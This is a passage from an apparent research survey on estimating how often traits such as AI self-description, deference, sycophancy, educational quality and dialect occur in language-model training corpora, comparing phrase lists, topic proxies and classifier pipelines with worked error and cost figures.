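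Šekrst had expected a model to learn the stock denial from chatbot-era web text. She gave OLMo 2 the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability was 0.001 for "feelings" and 0.96 for "access". This fits the ordinary English in Dolma, where "I don't have access" is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings". After instruction tuning, each word had a probability of roughly 0.25.

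These models were small, so a larger one might learn more from rare text. Šekrst also searched Dolma 1.7 as a proxy for OLMo 2's actual pretraining mix, which has 4.6 trillion tokens. Infini-gram has an index of that mix, so repeating the counts there would be easy.

### The wordings that the search would miss

Šekrst's list includes "I am an AI" but leaves out "I'm an AI", which is more natural in conversation. It also leaves out "as a large language model" and "my training data". Fictional machines describe themselves in many other ways. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL says that it is a HAL 9000 computer, and none of the phrases in the table would match that line.

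The list probably misses a larger share of AI self-description in pretraining text than in post-training text, because assistants tend to repeat a few formulas, while millions of people wrote the web. The search method adds to this bias. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, and its tokenizer treats "As" after a space differently from "As" at the start of a line or after a quotation mark. The searches of the Pile and Dolma therefore probably missed some cases where the phrase opened a paragraph or a quotation. Šekrst searched the post-training sets by matching plain text, which avoids the problem.

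Wordings missing from the list are very unlikely to reverse the comparison of rates between Dolma and the instruction mix. The four phrases in which the speaker says it is an AI or a language model have a combined rate of about 1.1 per billion tokens in Dolma and 10,050 per billion in the instruction mix. Even if the list missed 99% of the AI self-description in Dolma and none of it in the instruction mix, the instruction mix would still contain about 90 times as much per token.

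They could easily reverse the comparison of totals. On the same assumption, Dolma would contain about 285,000 AI self-descriptions and the instruction mix about 6,550. We therefore can't tell from the counts at which stage a model sees more examples.

The size of the gap between Dolma and the instruction mix also depends on the phrase. It is about 740-fold for "I am an AI" and 78,000-fold for "as an AI, I". Neither figure is a good estimate of the gap for AI self-description as a whole.

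### From a list of phrases to an estimate

To estimate how common the trait is, researchers need to know the phrase list's precision (the share of its hits that are real) and its sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds). In an invented example, they want to know how many of 10 million documents contain an AI describing itself.

Researchers start by drafting phrases, which they can take from known examples, model outputs and OLMoTrace. It helps to make two lists with different kinds of wording. List A has phrases about what the speaker is, such as "as an AI" and "I'm a language model". List B has phrases about how the speaker came to exist, such as "my training data" and "my developers". They count documents rather than occurrences, so that a transcript with fifty matches counts only once.

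List A flags 4,000 documents. The researchers label a random 200 of these and find that 150 contain an AI describing itself, so the precision is 75% and about 3,000 of the flagged documents are genuine matches. The standard error of the precision is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 2,760 to 3,240 genuine matches.

Elazar and colleagues used this kind of check when they searched for personal information with text patterns. They read 100 random matches of each type in each corpus and used the precision to adjust their counts. The pattern for phone numbers was 91% precise in OSCAR, a web corpus, but only 7% precise in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, so a precision figure from one corpus may be useless in another.

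Finding out what list A missed is harder. The direct method is to label a random sample of the documents it did not flag. Suppose the researchers read 2,000 of these and find one that contains an AI describing itself. At that rate, the list would have missed about 5,000 such documents among the 9,996,000 it did not flag. The true total would then be about 8,000, and the sensitivity would be 3,000 out of 8,000, or 37.5%.

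An estimate based on one document is very uncertain, though. The 95% range for the number missed runs from about 130 to 28,000, so the sensitivity could be from 10% to 96%. The researchers would have to label about 200,000 unflagged documents to find 100 examples, enough for a reasonably precise estimate.

Comparing the two lists is much cheaper. Suppose that after labelling, the researchers estimate that list B found 1,600 genuine documents and that 600 of these were also on list A. List A therefore caught 600 of the 1,600 documents that list B found, or 37.5%. If it catches the same share of all genuine documents, the total is

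3,000 × 1,600 / 600 = 8,000

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a document on one list is no more likely than any other genuine document to be on the other. This is often false. Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 chat transcripts in which an AI describes itself and 18,000 stories with such a passage. Each list includes 80% of the transcripts and 5% of the stories.

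| | True number | Found by each list | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 2,000 |
| Stories | 18,000 | 900 | 45 | 18,000 |
| Both together | 20,000 | 2,500 | 1,325 | about 4,700 |

Pooling the documents gives an estimate less than a quarter of the true number, because most of the overlap comes from transcripts, which both lists catch easily. Applying the formula to each kind of text separately gives the right answer. Real documents will never separate this neatly, but splitting them by source should remove some of the error.

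The estimate can also be too high if writers treat the phrases on the two lists as alternatives and rarely use both, which makes the overlap too small. If the researchers don't know which way the lists depend on each other, they should check the estimate against a random sample, even a small one.

### Why the method suits AI self-description better than deference

A speaker that describes itself as an AI usually has to name what it is, and English has fairly few words for that, such as "AI", "model", "robot" and "machine". Assistants also learn set phrases for describing themselves. A reader can often confirm a hit from the surrounding paragraph, although telling an AI speaking from a person quoting one may take more context. Any list of phrases will miss some cases, such as a story told by a household robot that never says what it is, but these are probably a minority.

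A list can also be less exact if its purpose is simpler. For example, a keyword blocklist for removing discussion of AI from a corpus can treat every mention of AI as a hit.

Deference has no such set of words, and an annotator can't label a phrase like "fair enough" without reading what came before it. Infini-gram helps a little because it can count places where two phrases, such as "I disagree" and "you're right", occur within 100 tokens of each other. But the count doesn't show whether the second phrase is a reply to the first, or even whether two people are speaking. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram checks only a sample of documents by default, so the count is approximate.

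Sensitivity is a much bigger problem than precision, which can be measured by labelling enough hits. Suppose a list of deferential phrases finds 6,000 genuine cases and we estimate its sensitivity at about 2%. The estimated total is then 300,000. If the sensitivity is really 1%, the total is 600,000, and if it is 3%, the total is 200,000. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter for a list that caught half the cases.

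Comparing two lists doesn't solve this, because the formula estimates only the number of cases that a list has some chance of catching. It leaves out silent deference, however good the lists are.

The researchers could instead read a random sample of conversations and look for deference directly. They would need to do that anyway to measure the phrase list's sensitivity. But once they have labelled enough conversations to measure it well, the sample already gives them an estimate of how common deference is, and the list adds little.

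## Can topic, source or surface style stand in for a trait?

Topic, page type and sentence style tend to go with traits such as deference, but counts based on them include a lot of text without the trait and miss some text that has it. Software can easily measure all three, whereas reading enough conversations to measure deference is slow.

### Topic: a blocklist for text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. To train models with and without such text, they wrote a blocklist and matched it against the full text of each document, ignoring case.

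| Kind of term | Number | Examples | Flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | on its own |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | on its own |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | on its own |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | on its own |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot | only together with a term from a row below |
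| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | only with an entity |
| "Negative" nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | only with an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | extinction | only with an entity |

The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the mid-training data. Probably far less than 9.30% of web text portrays AI as misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The list overcounts because Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives so that it would miss as little as possible.

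Some false matches are easy to predict. "Transformer" can also mean a piece of electrical equipment, and a review of a robot vacuum that mentions a dangerous staircase contains both an entity and a negative adjective. The entity and the adjective can be thousands of words apart, so long documents are more likely to be flagged by accident. Most of the flagged text was about science, software, biology and ecology, or the military and government.

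Tice and colleagues print extracts from three flagged documents that GPT-5.1 also picked out in a separate check. One reports on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript in which a guest predicts war between humans and any equally intelligent species. The third advises developers on which kinds of AI to avoid. None of the extracts describes an AI turning against people.

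The 9.30% also partly reflects a limit the researchers set. They aimed to flag less than 10% of the training data while catching all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with humans. With a limit of 15%, they could have kept more terms and reported a higher figure for the same corpus.

The list caught all 230 labelled documents, but that doesn't show it would catch nearly all relevant documents on the web. The labelled documents came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety, which tend to use the vocabulary on the list. The researchers also used these documents to design the list, so they are not an independent test. The list could easily miss a short story whose narrator turns out to be a machine but which never uses a word like "AI" or "robot".

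Other keyword lists have similar problems. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 cybersecurity terms, 17 of which were so general that they caused many false positives. The list also missed text in other languages because all its terms were English.

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a list of biology terms flagged 9.36% of mid-training documents, but a second check by a classifier that read the flagged documents confirmed only 4.96%. The list was meant to find knowledge relevant to biological weapons, a topic with its own vocabulary. The confirmed share would probably be much smaller for a list meant to find a kind of behaviour.

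As with a phrase list, researchers could turn the 9.30% into a prevalence by labelling random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged text. Suppose they read 500 flagged documents and find that 40 (8%) portray a misaligned AI. They then read 2,000 unflagged documents and find one (0.05%). Weighting each rate by its share of the data gives

0.093 × 0.08 + 0.907 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0079

or about 0.8%, less than a tenth of the flagged share. These numbers are invented. In a real audit, it would help to sample separately for each rule, since "Skynet" is probably a much better sign of a misaligned AI than "transformer" is.

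The 9.30% appears to be a share of tokens, since filtering left 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion. Auditors who sample documents at random would also have to weight them by length to get a comparable figure.

A document can have the correct topic label even though much of its text is about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Counting every token in the "medical" documents therefore includes a lot of other text, and ignoring the remaining documents leaves out many short medical passages.

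### Source and format: forum threads as a stand-in for deference

Researchers could count the kinds of page where people defer to each other, such as forum threads or advice columns, instead of counting topics. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that gives each page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Social Life, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Comment Section. An argument about brakes on a motoring forum would be Transportation by topic and Comment Section by format.

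Wettig and colleagues defined the categories and revised the definitions after checking how a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, applied them. Running that model on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they had it label 100,000 pages, had a smaller Llama model label a million, and trained two small classifiers to predict the labels. They then ran the classifiers on a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl.

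The topic classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of the pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, and the format classifier agreed on 91.8%. The confidence threshold excludes about a fifth of pages for format. Both figures measure agreement with a model rather than with people.

The format labels contain information that topic labels don't. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between the two at about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. When they grouped pages automatically by similarity, the groups mostly followed topic, so the format labels would be better than automatic groups for finding conversations.

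The names of the formats can mislead, however. Customer Support includes material such as troubleshooting guides, which involve no exchange with a customer, so it may contain less deference than its name suggests. Advice columns have no format of their own, so the classifier puts them in another one. Comment Section includes discussion forums because the models had trouble telling the two apart. The classifier also gives each page only its most prominent format, so a long news article with forty comments may count only as news.

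Suppose researchers use Comment Section and Q&A Forum pages, which together make up 9.1% of the corpus, as a stand-in for deference. Most of these pages probably contain no deference, since people on forums also joke, trade facts and argue without giving way. The count would also miss deference in novels, interviews and letters. If, for example, 3% of forum text and 0.5% of all other text contained deference, about 62% of the text with deference would be outside forums, because the rest of the corpus is so much larger.

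The rate for advice threads also depends on which behaviour is measured. In the human advice that Cheng and colleagues scored, 22% of replies offered emotional validation, but 60% accepted the asker's framing. Neither behaviour is the same as deference, and the validation figure may be too high. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that judge models sometimes counted sympathy for someone else in the story as validation of the asker.

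Forum replies may be less sycophantic than ordinary web text. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how strongly different texts activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside three models. In all three, human replies on Reddit scored below the average for pretraining text. This evidence is weak, because the researchers warn that the style of human replies affects the scores, but it is a reason not to assume that a corpus with more forum threads contains more sycophancy.

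Filtering makes the comparison even harder. Many developers keep only pages that a "quality" classifier scores highly, which changes the mix of formats. The table shows each format's percentage share before filtering and after two widely used filters.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
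| Audio Transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer Support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Counting Comment Section pages could give a wrong estimate of how much deference a filter leaves in a corpus, because filtering can also change the amount of deference per comment. The DCLM filter leaves almost three times as many of these pages as the FineWeb-Edu filter. But it selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, so the comments it keeps may be politer than the ones it drops.

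WebOrganizer is more useful for deciding where to take samples than as a stand-in for a trait. Researchers can label a few hundred passages from each format for the trait, estimate its rate in each format, and weight those rates by the formats' shares of the corpus. They save reading time this way without having to assume that forums, for example, are deferential.

### Surface style: five metrics and the Big Five

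A computer can also measure style directly, for example by counting commands or pronouns. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) used five such metrics to stand in for the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists use most. They continued training Llama-3-8B on 11 mixtures of text from the Pile, each about 69 million tokens. They then gave the models a multiple-choice personality questionnaire and measured the style of a 200,000-token sample from each mixture.

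The last column of the table gives the correlation between metric and trait across the 11 models, calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues published.

| Style metric | Trait | Expected direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative ratio: share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | positive | −0.32 |
| Lexical diversity: different words divided by total words | Openness | positive | −0.13 |
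| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | positive | +0.34 |
| Sentiment variance: how much sentences vary between positive and negative | Neuroticism | positive | −0.32 |
| Detachment index: "it", "he" and "they" minus "I", "we" and "you", per token | Agreeableness | negative | −0.09 |

Three of the five correlations go in the wrong direction. With 11 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the five is close.

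Imperative ratio is the clearest example of a surface feature failing to stand in for a trait. The mathematical mixture had the highest ratio, 0.121, about twice that of the next mixture, but the model trained on it ranked only seventh of 11 for extraversion, with a score of 2.99. All 11 models scored between 2.91 and 3.16, below the original Llama-3-8B's 3.33, so the extra training itself, whatever the text, may have lowered the scores.

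Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying the model became a "Polite Lecturer". They think mathematicians' frequent use of "we", as in "we denote", teaches the model to treat reasoning as a shared activity. This would make it agreeable rather than extraverted, and it did have the highest agreeableness score, 3.14.

The other models don't fit this explanation well. The one trained on technical forums and code had even more personal pronouns in its training data but a low agreeableness score, 2.88. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the forums' volatile sentiment, which they take as a sign that people there use "you" to correct each other. But the mixture of business emails and forums had just as many personal pronouns and almost as much volatility, and the model trained on it scored 3.08, which is above average.

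A simpler explanation is that imperatives in mathematics have little to do with assertiveness. Part of the mathematical mixture is computer-generated exercises full of instructions such as "Solve" and "Calculate". A grammar-based count treats these the same as orders from one person to another.

There may also be little difference in personality to explain. The questionnaire has about 1,000 items, or about 200 per trait if they are divided evenly. Answers to individual items had a standard deviation of about 1.3, which gives each extraversion score a standard error of 1.3 / √200, or about 0.09. The 11 extraversion scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so chance could account for nearly all the variation between them. Openness and conscientiousness scores varied somewhat more, with standard deviations of about 0.15.

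More broadly, with five metrics and only 11 models, it is easy to find an explanation for almost any result after the fact. If the metrics were random numbers, a regression using all five would still account for half of the variation in a trait on average (5 / (11 − 1)). Wang and colleagues also combine metrics, suggesting, for example, that long sentences make a model conscientious only when the vocabulary is repetitive. A regression using all five metrics and their ten possible pairs would have more coefficients than there are models, so it could fit any set of scores perfectly.

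The mixtures differ in subject as well as style, and some share sources. To test whether imperatives matter, researchers could rewrite the same documents with more or fewer of them, state which trait they expect to change, and then train a model on each version.

Style is also a poor guide to sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in longer conversations, tests the validation score from Cheng and colleagues' benchmark. The score flagged replies that acknowledged the user's feelings, even when they went on to give correct and independent advice. Counting warm phrases in a corpus would produce the same false positives. It would also miss deference without warmth, such as an employee who answers "Fine, I'll change it" to a manager they think is wrong.

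### When a proxy is good enough

Researchers can use a proxy to estimate how often a trait occurs, even if the two don't match document by document, as long as they know the ratio of trait to proxy and it stays about the same wherever they apply the proxy. For example, if there were always one deferential exchange for every four forum threads, they could estimate deference by counting threads.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) provides data that can be used to test whether topic can stand in for a trait, in this case toxicity. GPT-4o sorted three million web pages from three corpora. Pages that discussed a harm, such as news reports about violence, counted as "topical", and pages that expressed or promoted one counted as "toxic".

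| Corpus | Topical | Toxic | Both together | Toxic share of harm-related pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3.4% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 55% |
| C4 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 8.9% | 24% |
| FineWeb | 10.6% | 3.9% | 14.5% | 27% |

FineWeb has almost twice as many harm-related pages as Common Crawl but slightly fewer toxic ones, so using topic as a proxy for toxicity would rank the two corpora in the wrong order. Applying Common Crawl's ratio of toxic to harm-related pages to FineWeb would give an estimate of 7.9% toxic pages, about double the measured figure.

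Filtering explains much of the difference. The C4 and FineWeb filters removed pages with sexual or hateful keywords and kept more news, health and legal pages. The toxic share differs between corpora even within one kind of harm. Among pages related to sexual content, it was about 81% in Common Crawl, 50% in C4 and 39% in FineWeb. GPT-4o's labels also contain errors. On 491 expert-labelled pages, 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. These error rates may differ between corpora, but they would have to differ a lot to produce gaps this large.

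Researchers can check a proxy by labelling random samples from each source, including text the proxy doesn't flag. For example, if they used apologies as a proxy for deference, they would also label text that contains no apologies.

| Source | Passages with an apology | Estimated deferential passages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| News comments | 20,000 | 5,200 | 0.26 |
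| Fiction | 5,000 | 9,000 | 1.8 |

Forums and news comments could share one ratio, but fiction needs its own because its characters often defer without apologising. Pooling the three sources gives a ratio of 0.37, which would underestimate deference almost fivefold in a corpus containing only fiction.

A less stable ratio can still support a comparison if the difference in the proxy is large enough. Suppose the ratio of deference to apologies is between 0.2 and 0.3 in every source. If one corpus has twice as many apologies per million tokens as another, it has at least a third more deference (2 × 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33). If it has only 1.4 times as many apologies, either corpus could have more deference. In Mendu and colleagues' data, the highest ratio is about 2.3 times the lowest, so the 1.9-fold difference in harm-related pages between FineWeb and Common Crawl was too small to show which had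 more toxic pages.

The same uncertainty affects any comparison between how common traits are and how easily models learn them, especially if each trait has a different proxy. Researchers also need to repeat the check whenever the filters or sources change, because a ratio measured in one version of a corpus may be wrong for the next.

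## How do classifiers tag a trait across a large corpus?

A classifier doesn't need a phrase or topic to stand in for deference, because researchers train it on texts labelled for deference itself. A large language model can apply a rubric to such texts but costs too much to run on trillions of tokens. A small model is cheap to run but needs many thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Most large projects therefore combine the two, as Wettig and colleagues did for WebOrganizer:

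1. Write a rubric that defines the trait.
2. Have a large model, the LLM annotator, apply it to a random sample of the corpus.
3. Have people label some of the same texts and compare the results.
4. Train a small, fast classifier to reproduce the annotator's labels.
5. Run the small classifier over the whole corpus.
6. Choose the score above which a text counts as showing the trait.
7. Have people label a fresh sample from both sides of that threshold.

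Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large model, the teacher.

### Educational quality in FineWeb

The best-documented example concerns educational quality, which is easier to define than most dispositions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, created FineWeb-Edu by selecting the educational pages from FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

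The rubric gives a page up to five points, one for each criterion it meets. The first point requires only some basic information on an educational topic, and the fifth requires a page perfectly suited to teaching children. The annotator writes a short justification and then gives the total. Penedo and colleagues found that adding up points worked better than asking for a single rating. They also told the annotator to focus on primary and middle school material, so it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

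Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the annotator, scored 460,000 random pages from one of FineWeb's 96 web crawls. The student was an existing small model that turns a page into a list of numbers, with one added layer that turns those numbers into a score. The researchers trained only the added layer, using 410,000 of the pages, and tested the student on the other 50,000.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier has a reported F1 score of 82% for telling pages that scored 3 or more from the rest. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one figure, and here it overstates how well the classifier finds educational pages. The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives the full counts for 46,867 test pages, so we can work out the results at each threshold.

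| Minimum score | Share by Llama's labels | Share by the classifier | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 78% | 77% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 7.5% | 76% | 62% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 63% | 33% |

At a threshold of 3, these figures give an F1 of 68%. The reported 82% is probably an average of this and the F1 for non-educational pages, which is 97% because there are so many of them. With a rarer trait, such an average could be high even if the classifier missed most of the examples.

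At a threshold of 2, the classifier flags almost exactly the same share of pages as Llama, but only because its errors cancel out: more than a fifth of the pages it flags are wrong, and it misses about as many others. At a threshold of 4, it flags only half as many pages as Llama. Llama gave full marks to 125 pages, and the classifier gave full marks to only one of them. Models that predict a score often have this weakness because they tend to pull uncertain cases towards the average. A classifier trained to score flattery from 0 to 5 might estimate the frequency of mild flattery well but miss most of the extreme kind.

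Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 by training models on the pages kept at different thresholds and comparing the models' test scores. That makes sense for a filter, but it doesn't mean a page becomes educational at 3. By Hugging Face's figures, a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so the "educational" share of FineWeb is 9% or 36%, depending on the threshold.

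Other filters use even stricter thresholds. The pipeline in *LittleLearner* (2026), which selects text suitable for the first years of school, let through almost no harder material in tests but kept only 35–42% of the suitable documents. A count based on its output would therefore miss more than half of the suitable text. For measurement, knowing the error rates at the chosen threshold matters more than the threshold itself, because researchers can use those rates to correct the measured share.

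### Checking the annotator

The precision and sensitivity figures for FineWeb-Edu all measure how closely the classifier matches Llama's labels, so it could score perfectly even if those labels were wrong. Researchers need human labels to check whether Llama's are right.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the researchers sensibly labelled a test set without using any teacher model before comparing candidate teachers on it. Llama Guard 3 8B scored highest, but its average F1 across harm categories was only 52%, so even the best available annotator may not be good.

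Human checks are often small. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose an annotator for Romanian web pages, but only 50 were labelled by hand. The other 50 were translated pages that kept their scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Fifty texts may be enough to compare annotators on a quality that every page has to some degree, but a random 50 would contain only about one example of a trait found in 2% of texts.

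Accuracy also depends on how difficult the test texts are. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), LLM annotators matched human labels 98% of the time for ambition and 93% for envy, both much closer to dispositions than educational quality is. But a language model wrote the texts, and the researchers kept only those on which the human annotators agreed completely or almost completely. This removed borderline cases, which are common in ordinary web text.

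People should preferably label texts without seeing the model's labels, which may sway them. The effect was small in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), where two people checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 short texts. They agreed with the model 70–80% of the time when they could see its labels. When they couldn't, they agreed slightly less often and took about 50% longer.

### What a trillion tokens costs

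*Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) gives enough detail to compare the compute that large and small models need. The company labelled 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, for topic, page type, quality and other features. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B, had 32 billion parameters, and the student model trained on its labels had half a billion. At about 1,000 tokens per document, a trillion tokens is about 980 million documents. The teacher labelled 1.4 documents per second on one graphics processor (GPU), so it would need about 195,000 GPU-hours to label them.

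The dollar figures below assume a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. The GPUs differ (H100s for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, MI300Xs for the others), so the comparison is rough.

| Model | GPU-hours per trillion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | about 506,000 | $1.3 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 195,000 | $490,000 |
| Essential AI's student | about 3,750 | $9,400 |
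| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 400 | $1,000 |

Much of the speedup comes from shorter answers. Switching to the smaller student model made labelling only 3.6 times faster while it still read the full instructions and wrote long answers. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made labelling another ten times faster. Training the student to work without instructions made it 1.4 times faster again, for a total speedup of about 50 times.

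Commercial models can cost far more. *LittleLearner* estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, or $35 million per trillion tokens. That is around 70 times the estimate for Qwen, so these estimates depend heavily on the model, the prompt and the length of the answers. Labelling passages also costs more than labelling whole documents, because a 1,000-token document split into 250-token passages needs four requests instead of one.

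On random documents, the student's overall agreement with the reference labels was almost the same as its teacher's, with a kappa of 0.71 against the teacher's 0.74. The two differed much more on some individual labels. The student's agreement was 0.27 for spotting stray fragments of web code, down from the teacher's 0.74, and 0.72 for technical correctness, up from 0.52. The reference labels came from two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

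Researchers who only want to know how common a trait is don't need a student classifier. They could have a large model label 460,000 random documents, which would take 91 GPU-hours at Qwen's speed and cost about $230. For a trait found in 1% of the documents, the sampling error would be about 0.015 percentage points. The large model's labeling mistakes would then matter far more than sampling error, and a student would add mistakes of its own. Running a classifier over the whole corpus is worthwhile for filtering it, finding examples of a very rare trait, or comparing thousands of small sources.

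### Reasoning habits in mathematical text

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used an LLM annotator in this direct way. They wanted to explain why two models of similar size responded differently to the same training. The training was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen's attempts contained more of four habits:

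- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired answer.

Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on 1,000 example attempts at Countdown that displayed these habits. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen, even when the example solutions were wrong. Training on filler text of the same length didn't help.

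They then used Qwen-2.5-32B to measure how common the habits are in 200,000 random pretraining documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two open collections of mathematical web text. For each habit, they gave the model some examples and prompted it to count distinct occurrences. Verification and backtracking were infrequent, even in text chosen for its mathematics.

The published measure is the average number of occurrences per document, which doesn't show how many documents contain a habit. An average of 0.1 could mean one occurrence in one of every ten documents, or ten occurrences in one of every hundred. The average also doesn't measure the opportunity rate. A page of formulas has no failed attempt to abandon, and people who publish a solution usually leave out their failed attempts.

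Gandhi and colleagues don't report how often Qwen's labels were right on web text. They had designed the classification method for models' attempts at Countdown, where a line such as "this gives 1, not 22" is plainly verification. Textbook prose is harder to classify because a sentence such as "The reader should check that this holds" recommends verification without doing any, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to count it. A moderate error rate probably wouldn't change the finding that these habits are infrequent, but it might change a comparison between two habits or between the two collections.

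Finally, the researchers used Qwen's labels to build two sets of OpenWebMath documents of 8.3 million tokens each, one containing the habits and a control set with little sign of them. They continued Llama-3.2-3B's pretraining on each set separately, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on the enriched set performed about as well as Qwen. The control model improved little and behaved similarly to the original Llama.

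Qwen had also rewritten every document in both sets as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. It was told to include the habits in the train of thought for the enriched set, but was given no such instruction for the control set. The enriched set therefore contained any habits Qwen added as well as those it had found. The result is good evidence that a small amount of text rich in these habits can prepare a model to benefit from reinforcement learning. It is much weaker evidence about the original web pages, and it doesn't validate the labels, because the rewriting could have supplied the habits even if Qwen had chosen the documents badly.

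### African American Language in open corpora

Like a disposition, a language variety has no single string that marks it, because it runs through a person's grammar and vocabulary. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language 12 open corpora contain and how authentic it is. They define it as a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use, as do some other people. In its grammar, "He be driving" describes an action that happens regularly.

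One study used an existing classifier, trained on tweets, that gives each text a probability for each of several language varieties. The study counted a document if African American Language was the most likely variety. It scanned eight corpora in full and, for the largest corpora, used 250-gigabyte samples.

| Corpus | Share of documents flagged |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
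| DCLM-baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

The highest share is 200 times the lowest. Filtering accounts for some of this gap, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages and RedPajama-v2 is only lightly filtered. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

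To check the classifier, three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology judged 1,054 of the texts it had flagged in C4. The table shows how often they found features of African American Language, by the probability the classifier gave.

| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Confirmed by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
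| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong most often on the matches it scored highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, whose names resemble words common in African American tweets. A page with a hundred such names probably scores higher than a real conversation. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy for low precision, would therefore have lowered precision further.

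The annotators confirmed about 42% of the texts in the table, weighted by the number of documents. But the table covers only about 60,000 of the roughly 280,000 documents flagged in C4. The human check left out the rest, which had probabilities below 0.5. It also left out unflagged documents, so nobody knows how much African American Language the classifier missed. The true share in C4 could be lower or higher than 0.07%.

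The annotators also judged whether a native speaker had probably written each text, and thought this unlikely for 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language. They suspected that most of these were not written by a human. Others came from companies' social media accounts imitating the style, or from forum posts that exaggerated it. Combined, the two results imply that only about a fifth of the flagged documents in the table both contained African American Language and seemed authentic. The annotators probably misjudged some texts, since annotators in an earlier study thought 21% of texts by human writers of African American Language were unnatural or not human.

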